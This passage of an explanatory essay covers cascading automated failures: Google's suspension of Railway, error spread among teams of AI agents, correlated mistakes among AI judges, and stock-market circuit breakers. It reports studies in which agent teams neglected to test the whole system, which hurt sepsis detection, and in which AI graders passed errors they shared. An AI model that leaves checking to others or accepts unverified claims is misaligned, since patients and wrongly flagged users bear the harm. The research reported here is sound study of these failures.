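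Google acknowledges in a help page for cloud customers that its algorithms may flag legitimate behaviour as malicious "in extremely rare instances". Even if such mistakes are that rare, counting them by account gives Railway the same weight as a hobby project, although far more people depend on Railway. A company that suspends accounts automatically could reduce the damage by requiring a person to approve any suspension that would affect many other people.

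### Google's promise from 2018

Google had promised to be more careful after a similar mistake. In June 2018, it suspended a customer who used Google Cloud to monitor hundreds of wind turbines and scores of solar plants in eight countries. Google threatened by email to delete the project unless the customer resolved the problem within three days. It later said the deadline should have been 30 days.

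The following month, it announced new rules in Google Cloud's *Improving our account management policies to better support customers* (2018). 9to5Google's *Google Cloud establishes new polices to prevent & delay suspensions, increasing support* and Tech Monitor describe three levels of protection:

| Type of customer | What Google promised |
|---|---|
| Established, with offline payment | No automatic suspension for suspected fraud |
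| Established, paying online | Five days' notice before a suspension |
| Others | A second human review before a suspension |

Railway spent about $2 million a month at Google Cloud and had been a customer since at least 2023, so it should have counted as established. Under these rules, Google shouldn't have suspended it for suspected fraud without warning, regardless of how it paid.

But Google may treat cryptocurrency mining as a different kind of violation, and it is unclear whether the promise still applied in 2026. Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines* now state that a suspension shuts down running software and that project owners are notified by email. SSLMate's operator says he never received an email for the initial suspension. Google Cloud says suspended customers can appeal after completing the steps it requires to fix the problem, but a customer who has done nothing wrong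 may have nothing to fix.

### What Railway planned to change

Khanduri and De Arkland accept "full responsibility for the architectural decisions" that let one supplier's action take down the whole platform. This seems fair, because although Google made the initial mistake, Railway's design spread the effects to machines that Google didn't control. Railway also had several warnings. It had complained about problems with Google in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and in February 2026 it acknowledged that single failures tended to cascade through its "tightly coupled systems".

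Railway plans to let its proxies find customers' software without relying on Google. It will also spread its database across Amazon's machines and its own, and keep Google only as a backup for the systems that handle visitors' requests.

The new database is meant to keep working as long as a majority of its copies, called a quorum, can communicate. With one copy at each of three suppliers, Railway could lose any one supplier and still have two copies. If Google hosted two of the three, a suspension by Google would leave only one, and the database would stop. Using three suppliers wouldn't help if Railway installed the same faulty software on all three copies.

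InfoQ quoted one customer who said they had made an emergency move to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. This removes their dependence on Railway but may make them dependent on a single Microsoft account instead. During the outage, customers couldn't retrieve their database backups because the dashboard and the API were down. A recent backup they could reach without Railway or any of its suppliers would at least have let them restart their software elsewhere.

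## Errors passed between AI agents

AI agents can use tools and carry out several steps of a task by themselves. Companies often split large jobs among several agents, so that one plans the work, others do parts of it and another reviews the result. Each agent works from text that another one wrote, so mistakes spread through the content of their messages. Railway's customers, by contrast, lost their service without anybody making a judgement about them.

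Suppose the storage company in the swimming coach's case handles its flags with three agents. The first summarises the flag as "user uploaded abuse material". The second looks up the rules for such users and recommends a permanent ban. The third drafts a letter explaining which rules the coach broke. That explanation depends on the video showing abuse, though the letter may never mention the video.

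Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, would count the third agent as having adopted the error. By their definition, an agent adopts a false claim if its output states the claim or if its conclusion would fail without it. Searching the messages for the original sentence would therefore miss some affected agents.

### When an error grows

Xie and colleagues model a team as a network in which some agents read the output of others. They use two numbers:

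- β is the chance that an agent adopts the error in one round from one agent that holds it.
- δ is the chance that an agent holding the error drops it in one round, for example because it checks a source.

If $s_i(t)$ is the probability that agent $i$ holds the error in round $t$, then

$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\Bigl[1-\prod_{j}\bigl(1-\beta s_j(t)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where the product covers every agent $j$ whose messages agent $i$ reads. The first term is the chance that the agent already held the error and kept it. The second is the chance that it didn't hold the error but adopted it from at least one other agent.

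While the error is still rare, it tends to grow if

$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta.$$

Here $A$ is a table showing who reads whom, and its spectral radius $\rho(A)$ measures how strongly the network multiplies something that agents keep passing around. For a hub that exchanges messages with four workers, one can find $\rho(A)$ by giving the hub a weight of 2 and each worker a weight of 1, then replacing each agent's weight with the sum of the weights of the agents it reads. The hub gets 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 and each worker gets 2. Every weight has doubled, so $\rho(A) = 2$.

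If β is 0.3 and δ is 0.2, βρ(A) is 0.6. This is greater than δ, so the error grows, at first by a factor of 1 − 0.2 + 0.6 = 1.4 each round. If the hub has a 2% chance of holding the error and each worker 1%, these rise to 2.8% and 1.4% in the next round. Growth slows as fewer unaffected agents remain, and in the full equation the chances level off at about 71% for the hub and 52% for each worker. To make the error shrink from the start, the team would have to raise δ above 0.6 or lower β below 0.1. The ratio βρ(A)/δ, which is 3 here, plays much the same role as R in the models of bank failure.

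### A chain of agents

The criterion fails for a one-way chain, in which each agent reads only the one before it. The first agent reads no other agent, so its weight becomes 0 after one round. The second agent's weight becomes 0 a round later, and in a chain of five, every weight is 0 after five rounds. The spectral radius is therefore 0, so βρ(A) can never exceed δ, however readily the agents accept each other's output.

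An error can still reach the last agent in a chain. If each agent works once and has a 0.92 probability of adopting the error, the chance that it survives four hand-offs is 0.92⁴, or about 72%. If the error instead stays permanently in the first agent's instructions, and β is 0.3 and δ is 0.2 as in the hub example, the equation eventually gives the fifth agent a 38% chance of holding it.

The criterion tests whether an error keeps growing as messages circulate, but messages in a chain stop at the last agent. That agent may be the one that bans the user, so an error that reaches it even once could lead to a ban.

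Xie and colleagues' data show the same problem. They planted a random codeword in a chain of five agents and found that, on average, 92% of the agents ended up repeating it. With their best estimates for this chain, a β of 0.92 and a δ of 0.005, the criterion wrongly predicts no growth. They describe the criterion as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

The equation closely matched the codeword's spread in all four kinds of network tested, but this is fairly weak evidence because two numbers, β and δ, were chosen to fit four points on each curve. The codeword also had no meaning, so the agents had no reason to correct it, and δ came out close to zero. δ could be much higher for errors that agents can recognise.

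### Planting an outdated notice

In a more realistic experiment, Xie and colleagues imitated an accidental error by putting a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source into one agent's instructions. They tested six popular frameworks for building teams of agents, with three or four agents in each team.

| Framework | How messages travel | Agents holding the error at the end |
|---|---|---|
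| MetaGPT | Along a chain | 100% |
| LangChain | Along a chain | 89.2% |
| LangGraph | Through a hub | 100% |
| CrewAI | Through a hub | 100% |
| AutoGen | In a shared conversation | 100% |
| CAMEL | In a shared conversation | 100% |

Some of the teams included a reviewer, but this didn't reliably stop the error. A reviewer that has no information about the data source can't detect that the notice is out of date.

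How far the error spread depended heavily on where it began. When Xie and colleagues planted it at the hub, it reached every agent in both hub frameworks. When they planted it at a worker, it reached an average of only 9.7% of agents in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. In a team of four, one affected worker would already make up 25%, so the error may often not have appeared even in the output of the worker that received it.

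Such a large difference is hard to explain with the model, because when every link has the same β, the error eventually reaches the same level wherever it starts. Perhaps the workers treated the hub's messages as orders, while the hub treated theirs as reports it could ignore. This gives companies another reason to check flags at the hubs first.

Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct over time, as later work builds on them. When they intervened at step 2, the agents had produced one round of work based on the error, compared with 3.9 rounds at step 6. But they counted the work affected before the correction, which naturally increases with delay, so the result doesn't show whether the agents resisted being corrected.

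### Measuring each agent separately

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) estimate how strongly each agent passes on errors, rather than assuming that all agents respond alike. They run a team of agents on the same question with and without an error and compare what each agent reads and writes in the two runs. They then combine the estimates for each agent along the routes that messages took.

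For example, if three agents in a chain pass on 80%, 50% and 25% of a change in their input, the final answer changes by 10% as much as the original input (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25). The method also works for chains whose spectral radius is 0, because it adds up the effects along each route.

Yu and colleagues tested the method with three models and six ways of organising a team. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects, which would be 1 if the method put every test condition in the right order, averaged 0.84. It was only 0.47 for a regression that went directly from the planted error to the final answer. But the new method was only slightly better at predicting the size of each effect, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 compared with 0.25 or 0.26. It is therefore more useful for finding the most fragile team than for predicting how much damage an error will do.

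The method can also help locate a fault. When the researchers disabled one agent's function, the method identified that agent 77% of the time, compared with 43% for choosing the agent whose behaviour had changed most. An agent may behave oddly only because it received bad input, so the agent that changed most isn't necessarily the one where the problem began.

Their experiments also distinguish common failure from contagion. An error in the material that every agent read reduced the accuracy of final answers by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Giving the error to only one agent reduced it by about 2 to 4 points, because the others still had the correct material. It could help if every agent in the storage company's team examined the original video or the coach's explanation, instead of only the first agent's summary.

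### Chains that reduce errors

Agents can also correct each other. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) asked agents about ten subjects, such as photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original question and all the earlier answers. The researchers split every answer into single claims and scored each from 0 to 1 on how poorly reference facts supported it.

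In chains of three agents, the average error score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last, so about 64% of the measured error remained. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, possibly because the later agents removed true statements along with unsupported ones.

These results are consistent with the experiment with the outdated notice. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about photosynthesis, so a second agent can often detect a mistake in the first one's answer. But its training gives it no way to check where a particular company keeps its data. A wrong flag on the swimming coach is more like the outdated notice, because a model's general knowledge can't establish whether this man is innocent.

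### Tracking where each claim came from

Xie and colleagues built a defence that reads every message before the next agent receives it. It works in four steps.

1. It splits the message into single claims.
2. It compares each claim with a "lineage graph", a record of earlier claims that includes where each came from and whether the system has confirmed it.
3. It passes on claims that the confirmed ones support. If a claim contradicts them, it returns the message with the conflicting evidence and asks the sender to rewrite it.
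4. It handles all other claims according to one of three settings. The fast setting forwards them with a warning, the balanced one checks those from influential agents, and the strict one checks them all.

If an agent keeps repeating a contradicted claim, the defence eventually removes the claim so that the team can continue.

The following averages come from tests in which the researchers inserted false claims. Tokens are the small pieces of text that language models process, and AI companies usually charge by the token.

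| Method | Runs whose final result avoided the false claim | Tokens per usable, uninfected result | Time per such result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 12,749 | 92 seconds |
| Fast setting | 89% | 21,227 | 150 seconds |
| Balanced setting | 93% | 30,844 | 180 seconds |
| Strict setting | 94% | 57,610 | 218 seconds |

The strict setting used 2.7 times as many tokens as the fast one and prevented only about five more failures per 100 runs. These are averages, and results varied widely. In one hub framework, the fast setting succeeded in only 58% of the runs with one type of false claim.

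Blocking false claims was essential to the defence. When Xie and colleagues let it detect them but not block them, it succeeded in only 3% of runs, about the same as with no defence, and still used almost 35,000 tokens. Similarly, recognising a false alarm at Kenwood High School didn't help while others could still act on it.

The defence also depends on knowing which claims are true. In these tests, it could consult a knowledge base the researchers had built for the purpose. No such source exists for the coach's video. If the system wrongly confirmed that the video showed abuse, it would treat that finding as trusted evidence and might block a later agent's correct objection.

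Even so, a record of origins would show a human reviewer that all three agents had relied on the same flag. If the reviewer cleared the coach, the record would also list the later messages that needed correcting.

### Why agents in teams check less

A team of AI agents could catch its own mistakes if one agent tested the finished work, but each may leave this to the others. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility when it happens among people. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Aligning AI Teams* by asking agents to build a classifier for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

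The classifier had to decide which hospital patients to treat. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so it could not meet both goals. The researchers gave the job either to a single agent or to a manager agent and eight programmer agents, all running the same model.

The agent team's classifier caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, 36 with Claude Opus 4.7, and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 1 and 5 points with the two weakest models.

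The programmers mostly kept to the parts the manager had assigned them, so nobody was responsible for the whole classifier. Compared with a single agent, a team was less likely to run the complete classifier on real data, notice that it missed patients, and try to fix it. Staying within an assigned task is often sensible, since an agent that changes everyone else's work could cause other problems.

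Across all five models, the average gap was about 24 points. It fell to 4 points when Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for testing, noticing and fixing, so these three behaviours explained 84% of it. This result calls for some caution because the behaviours were labelled by another Claude model, which had information on how each classifier had performed. It might have been more likely to label behaviour as negligent in the runs that went badly, although it had to support every label with a quotation.

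*AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026), which introduced the sepsis task, reports that when some agents identified a problem, the warning often didn't reach the others.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried separate reviewers, peer review among programmers and review by the manager, but these didn't consistently close the gap, even with instructions to look for safety problems. The best approach combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent that was responsible for the finished system and could change any part of it.

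The results were less clear when agents built a news recommender meant to limit misinformation. Mythos Preview now had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. Opus 4.7 was the only model for which less checking consistently explained part of the gap. The researchers tested no models from other companies, so it is unclear how general the effect is.

Applying the sepsis result to flags raises another problem. A system can catch more sepsis cases by treating more people, including healthy ones, so the "safer" systems probably produced more false positives. Similarly, a safety lead told only to catch child abusers might make wrongful bans more common. The lead would also need to be responsible for the people the system wrongly accuses.

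### When AI reviewers share the same mistakes

Kim and colleagues found that different models often make the same mistakes, so a reviewer from another AI developer may miss the same errors as a company's own agents. A model grading other models' answers tends to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marks shared mistakes as correct.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers both accept a false claim:

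$$P(\text{both accept}) = p_1 p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of false claims that each checker accepts, and $r$ is the correlation between their errors. The first part is what one would expect from independent checkers, and the second is the effect of making mistakes together. In the following examples, both checkers have the same error rate:

| Each checker's error rate | Correlation | False claims that both accept |
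|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1.0% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| 5% | 0.36 | 2.0% |

Gorbett and colleagues measured the two correlations by reading models' internal states. The averages were 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. In this example, choosing a checker from another family helps a little, but halving the error rate helps more. In Gorbett and colleagues' data, pairs from different families both accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another way of reading the internal states, pairs from different families did slightly worse, at 8.9% compared with 8.4% for pairs from the same family.

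Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the correct answers. They asked models to judge pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models accept both claims, they must share at least one mistake. A company could similarly ask its checkers whether a video shows abuse and, separately, whether it is innocent. But if both checkers consistently judged an innocent video to be abusive, this wouldn't reveal their mistake.

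Adding more models has limited value too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes nine votes worth about as much as

$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.39} \approx 2.2$$

independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, although independent models would be expected to do this less than once. When they all agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Kohli also tried more sophisticated ways of counting the votes, which recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost through shared errors.

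In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the others often outvoted it. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems and found 17 that every model got wrong. No voting system can choose a correct answer that none of its members gave. All the models failed together about 2.5 times as often as the correlations between pairs of models predicted, so testing checkers two at a time may underestimate how often a whole panel will fail. The exact ratio is uncertain because it is based on only 17 such problems.

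A model's confidence isn't a reliable way to detect shared errors either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. GPT-4.1 shared wrong answers with two of the three significantly more often than expected by chance, and the models tended to repeat these answers when asked again. The sample is small, but the result suggests that asking each model several times won't necessarily expose a shared error.

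People's errors seem to be less alike than AI models' errors, at least in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* gives typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters' errors, far below those between the three AI models it tested. A human reviewer could therefore add more independent evidence than a second model, as long as the reviewer looks at the original material before reading the first model's verdict.

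Companies can still choose models that construct their answers differently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured these differences across 38 models by testing how well pairs of answers compress together. Groups of five models chosen for these differences gave about 10% fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups. The gain is modest, but the method requires no access to the models' internals.

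### How planted errors differ from a wrong flag

Like a wrong flag, the outdated notice is plausible, comes from a source that agents normally trust and carries no sign of doubt. An agent that accepts the notice without checking it might also accept a flag that a user "uploaded abuse material". But four differences make it hard to apply the measured rates to flags on people.

- The researchers made sure that an error was present. A spread of 100% doesn't show how often agents produce errors in the first place.
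- The planted claims were all false, so a team that distrusted every message would have resisted them perfectly. Distrusting every flag would leave real offenders active.
- Xie and colleagues counted how many agents held the error. For a banned user, it may matter only whether the one agent that can close accounts believes it.
- The test tasks ended after a few rounds. A flag can remain in a database for years and reach agents that had no part in the original decision.

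Kim and colleagues studied something closer to a judgement about a person in a simulated hiring experiment. Each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if each firm had ranked them independently at random. Some of these applicants were presumably unsuitable, so 20% isn't an error rate. The firms also never saw each other's decisions, so the experiment measured judgements the models shared rather than errors that spread from one firm to another.

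A better test for flags would give teams of agents a mix of true and false accusations against invented people. Some case files would contain evidence of innocence, such as a father's messages to his child's doctor. Researchers could count how many guilty and innocent people the agents banned, and how many wrongful bans they lifted after someone withdrew the original flag.

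## What trading halts do in falling markets

Stock exchanges have had circuit breakers since 1988, far longer than companies have had automated bans. If many people sell at once and few are ready to buy, the price drops, which can frighten others into selling too. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares this to a bank run. A halt gives buyers time to arrive, but it also prevents people who need to sell from doing so, and some may rush to sell before it starts.

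### The American rules

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell 22.6%. The exchanges introduced market-wide halts the following year. The current version depends on how far the S&P 500, a broader index, has fallen since the previous day's close. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) sets out the rules:

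| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Trading ends for the day | Trading ends for the day |

A separate system, called limit up-limit down, covers individual shares and funds. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) describes how it worked in 2015. For most of the day, a large company's shares could trade only within 5% of roughly their average price over the previous five minutes. If the best offer stayed at the edge of that band for more than 15 seconds, trading paused for at least five minutes. For a share that had averaged $100, trading would pause if the best offer stayed at $95 for that long. But because the average follows the price, a share that falls slowly can lose much more than 5% in a day without a pause.

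The exchanges have changed the market-wide triggers several times. The first halt came on 27 October 1997, when the Dow had fallen only 4.54%. Trading resumed after 30 minutes, and 24 minutes later the Dow hit a second trigger that closed the market for the day. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, concluded that the triggers were too low. Many people also suspected that traders had sold faster after the first halt because the second trigger was so close. The exchanges then raised the first trigger to 10%. They later lowered it to 7% because a 9% crash in 2010 hadn't set it off.

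### Five seconds in the flash crash

That crash, on 6 May 2010, lasted 13 minutes. Much of the selling was in E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* summarises the official findings. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., one fund manager's program sold about 35,000 contracts. Among long-term investors, sellers sold about 80,000 contracts in total, while buyers bought only about 50,000.

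At 2:45:28, the futures exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned and the price began to rise. The fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51, so the recovery can't have started because that seller stopped.

This is the most encouraging example of a pause, but nobody knows what the price would have done without it. The pause also didn't protect individual shares, which suffered a second crisis from about 2:45. About 14% of securities fell at least 10% below their 2:40 price, and some traded for one cent. The limits on single shares were partly a response to this.

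### Nearly 1,300 halts in one day

On the morning of 24 August 2015, those limits caused 1,278 trading halts. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, 1,058 of them were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each. Most of these products are funds that own a basket of shares and themselves trade on an exchange.

Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That is risky if they can't trade those shares or don't know their current price. By 9:35 a.m., five minutes after the opening, the New York Stock Exchange had opened trading in only 38% of its S&P 500 stocks. InvestmentNews reports that the missing prices helped cause rapid declines in fund prices, which then triggered the halts.

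Late openings can't explain everything, though. Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings on the SEC's August 24 Data Dump*, points out that a fund tracking the Nasdaq-100 index had just as large a pricing problem, although none of the shares it held were listed in New York. Nadig also reports that 60% of the halts interrupted prices as they were recovering from their lows.

The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) compares three funds that track the S&P 500. Trading in one paused twice, and between the pauses the gap between its buying and selling prices grew to more than 250 times the average. The gap in the other two was about six times its usual size. The pauses may have driven traders away from the first fund, or its poor pricing may have caused both the pauses and the gap. Trading in another fund in the study paused 11 times that day.

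Meanwhile, the market-wide halt never started. The largest S&P 500 fund fell 7.8%, but the official index fell only 5.2%, according to the SEC findings republished in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. The index was still using Friday's closing prices for shares that hadn't yet opened in New York. With current prices, it would probably have fallen past the 7% that triggers a halt.

### China's rule of January 2016

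China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016, after a turbulent fall in share prices the previous year. It had a first trigger at 5% and a second at 7%, which closed the market for the day. It tripped on 4 and 7 January, two of its first four trading days, and China quickly abolished it.

China's two triggers were close together and the second ended trading, as in the United States in 1997. An American advisory subcommittee later cited evidence that selling had intensified as the fall neared 7%, because people wanted to trade before the market closed. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed the adjustment of prices to news and contributed to volatility. But with only two days of data, it is hard to separate the rule's effects from those of whatever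 made people start selling.

### Four halts in March 2020

The S&P 500 reached the 7% trigger four times in ten days as the COVID-19 pandemic spread:

| Date | Halt began (Eastern Time) | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

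The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. All of the more than 9,000 shares and funds stopped trading promptly, and every S&P 500 share was trading again within 15 minutes after each halt ended. Prices were also less volatile after trading resumed.

The group consisted of the exchanges and their industry regulator, with advisers from large trading firms, so it was largely judging its members' own system. It has strong evidence that the halt mechanism worked, but weaker evidence that the halts calmed trading. Trading is usually most volatile in the first 15 minutes of the day, and three of the halts began within six minutes of the opening, so prices might have settled somewhat without them. The index also fell further after every halt.

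Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, looked at the same days and found "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index approached the trigger. In Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Chen suggests that the market was responding to a major shock and would probably have been fine without the halts.

### The magnet effect

In 1994, the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam argued that a circuit breaker can cause the fall it is meant to stop, because traders who expect a halt sell sooner. This is called the magnet effect.

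Suppose an index has fallen 6% and trading will halt if the fall reaches 7%. A trader who wants to sell today can sell everything immediately, at a price 0.5% worse than if they sold gradually. If they wait and the halt comes first, they expect to lose 2%.

1. The chance of a halt is 20%. Waiting costs the trader an average of 0.4%, which is less than 0.5%, so they wait.
2. Other traders would lose 4% in a halt. Waiting would cost them an average of 0.8%, so they sell now, and the index falls further.
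3. The chance of a halt rises to 30%. Waiting would now cost the first trader 0.6%, so they sell too.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a model to compare the same market with and without a circuit breaker. In the model, a halt stops investors from adjusting their holdings when news arrives. This makes shares riskier to own, so prices are generally lower with a breaker. As the market approaches the level that triggers a halt, prices swing more and sharp falls become more likely, which makes a halt more likely.

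In E-mini futures trading from 2013 to 2020, volatility, trading volume and the tendency towards large falls all increased as the market came closer to the circuit breaker's trigger, as the model predicts. But the breaker's effect is difficult to isolate, because a market near the trigger has usually had very bad news, which also makes it more volatile.

The Working Group found no magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell as a halt nears, at the 7% or 13% triggers. On 11 March 2020, the S&P 500 fell as much as 6.07% without reaching 7%, and on 16 March it stopped short of 13%. On the other three halt days, it fell past 7% and settled at levels that had no obvious connection with either trigger. The evidence is thin because, in the years the group examined after the single-share limits began, the index had fallen 6% on only five days, and on four of them it went on to 7%. The World Federation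 of Exchanges, a trade body, reported in 2022 that traders had held back before the March 2020 halts instead of rushing to sell, and that prices steadied afterwards.

Studies of limits on single securities disagree as well. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) cites research that found a magnet effect in 439 Taiwanese shares and in South Korea. It also cites a study of US Treasury bond futures in which prices tended to turn back before reaching the limit. The effect probably depends on the market and on how much traders expect to lose if they cannot trade.

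If so, the trigger matters a lot. Chen recommends wider limits in markets that normally swing more, and wants regulators to look for direct signs of disorderly trading instead of relying on price alone. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* reaches a similar conclusion using another model, in which a halt triggered by volatility weakens the magnet effect.

### Mistakes and bad news

A pause has a better chance of ending a fall that began with a mistake, because the price should recover once people notice the mistake. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulated a market in which erroneous orders pushed a share's price down. Halts and price limits both reduced the fall and were about equally effective when they had the same settings. According to the paper, this result may not apply to falls with other causes or to halts based on an index.

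*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) simulated AI agents that traded on a fake headline. Requiring a second source stopped them from acting on it, but when a random half of the 400 agents were not subject to this check, the market still crashed in 88% of runs. The market never crashed when the researchers added a fast rule-based control and a limit that stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3% of a full position. The limit had to stop the agent without selling its holdings, since forced sales can deepen a fall.

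A pause in trading may do little against persistent bad news, as South Korea's experience in 2026 shows. The "sidecar" on its exchange suspends computer-driven program trading for five minutes. By 30 July, the exchange had used it 43 times that year in the main market, compared with 26 times in the crisis year of 2008 (Lee, 2026, *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*). Prices often kept falling until they triggered a full halt.

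In South Korea, a full halt starts after an 8% fall and lasts 20 minutes, followed by a 10-minute auction, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). Prokerala's *Seoul shares in free fall, bourse operator issues circuit breaker for Kospi* (2026) reports that the main index closed 10.84% down on 28 July despite a halt. The eighth full halt of the year came the next day. Investors were worried that spending on AI wouldn't pay off, and half an hour without trading couldn't settle that question. The halts didn't end the selling, though the falls might have been worse without them.

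### When a pause helps

A set procedure for reopening has some of the most direct evidence among the conditions proposed for a useful pause. After the March 2020 halts, some funds reopened through auctions that limited the price and ran longer if orders fell outside the limit. These funds were less likely to pause again within 5 or 30 minutes than funds without such auctions. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups traded on different exchanges and may have differed in other ways.

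The episodes also support stopping connected markets together. In 2010, only futures trading paused, and individual shares then collapsed. In 2015, funds were trading while many of the shares they owned were not. In March 2020, shares, options and futures all stopped, although the futures exchange had to halt trading manually and did so about a minute late. About 4,400 futures contracts were traded in that minute, and the options exchanges had to cancel about 5,000 late trades. But no study has isolated the effect of coordination, and futures recovered in 2010 without it.

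It is plausible that pauses should be short, since in the model by Chen and colleagues the harm comes from investors being unable to trade. Five seconds seemed to be enough in 2010, but an official advisory committee thought that might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. None of the four episodes lets us compare pauses of different lengths under the same conditions.

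It is also plausible, but unproven, that a pause helps by letting new information arrive. The five-second pause in 2010 gave buyers time to place orders but hardly any time to learn about the economy. In March 2020, nobody could find out during a 15-minute halt how bad the pandemic would be. Since October 2020, futures have been allowed to reopen five minutes before shares, so that their prices can guide the share auctions. This is a sensible way to produce information during a halt, but the rule took effect after the March halts, so they don't show whether it works.

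## Circuit breakers for automated decisions

A market halt stops everyone from trading, including people who have nothing to do with the panic. Companies that act on flags can be more selective, holding back one ban or stopping one program while everything else continues.

In the earlier example, each system passes a flag to 8 others, and 20% of them act on it and pass it on, so R is 1.6. If each system had 4 recipients instead, R would be 4 × 0.20 = 0.8, and a false positive would die out after an average of 5 systems had acted on it. If the share acting on the flag and passing it on also fell to 10%, R would be 0.4 and the average would be 1.7 systems.

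This assumes that the 4 recipients who no longer get the flag were as likely to act on it as the others. If those 4 never acted on it, the remaining 4 would act 40% of the time, and R would still be 1.6.

### Reviewing flags before passing them on

The service with a million accounts raised 10,980 flags, of which 9,990 were wrong. At five minutes each, reviewing them all takes 915 hours, or nearly half a year's work for one person. If a reviewer's time costs $30 an hour, the review costs $27,450, or $2.50 per flag. If reviewers recognised three quarters of the false positives, they would spare about 7,500 innocent people at a cost of less than $4 each.

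Reviewing flags usually takes the least time if the company that raised them does it. If that company sends every flag to 8 others without reviewing any, and each of them reviews all the flags, they spend a total of 7,320 hours. Some of that work is still useful, because a recipient may have evidence that the sender lacks, such as the user's conversations.

At the same error rates, a service with a billion accounts would need 915,000 hours of review, or about 460 full-time reviewers. A better classifier would reduce this. If the first service wrongly flagged 0.1% of innocent users instead of 1%, it would have 1,989 flags to review, taking 166 hours.

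Review also delays action against real offenders. Ten reviewers working eight hours a day would need more than 11 days to get through the 10,980 flags. If they handled the flags in order of arrival, the average offender would keep their account for almost six days longer. That delay may be acceptable for spam, but not when somebody is arranging to meet a child.

Reviewing the most urgent flags first solves much of this problem. If one in 400 of these flags were urgent, the same share as among CyberTipline reports in 2025, ten reviewers could check all 27 or so in 15 minutes. Urgent flags can be hard to recognise, though, because a photograph may contain no sign that a child is in danger now. A company could also report apparently urgent cases immediately, state that nobody has reviewed them, and send the result of its review later.

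### Reviewers who defer to the software

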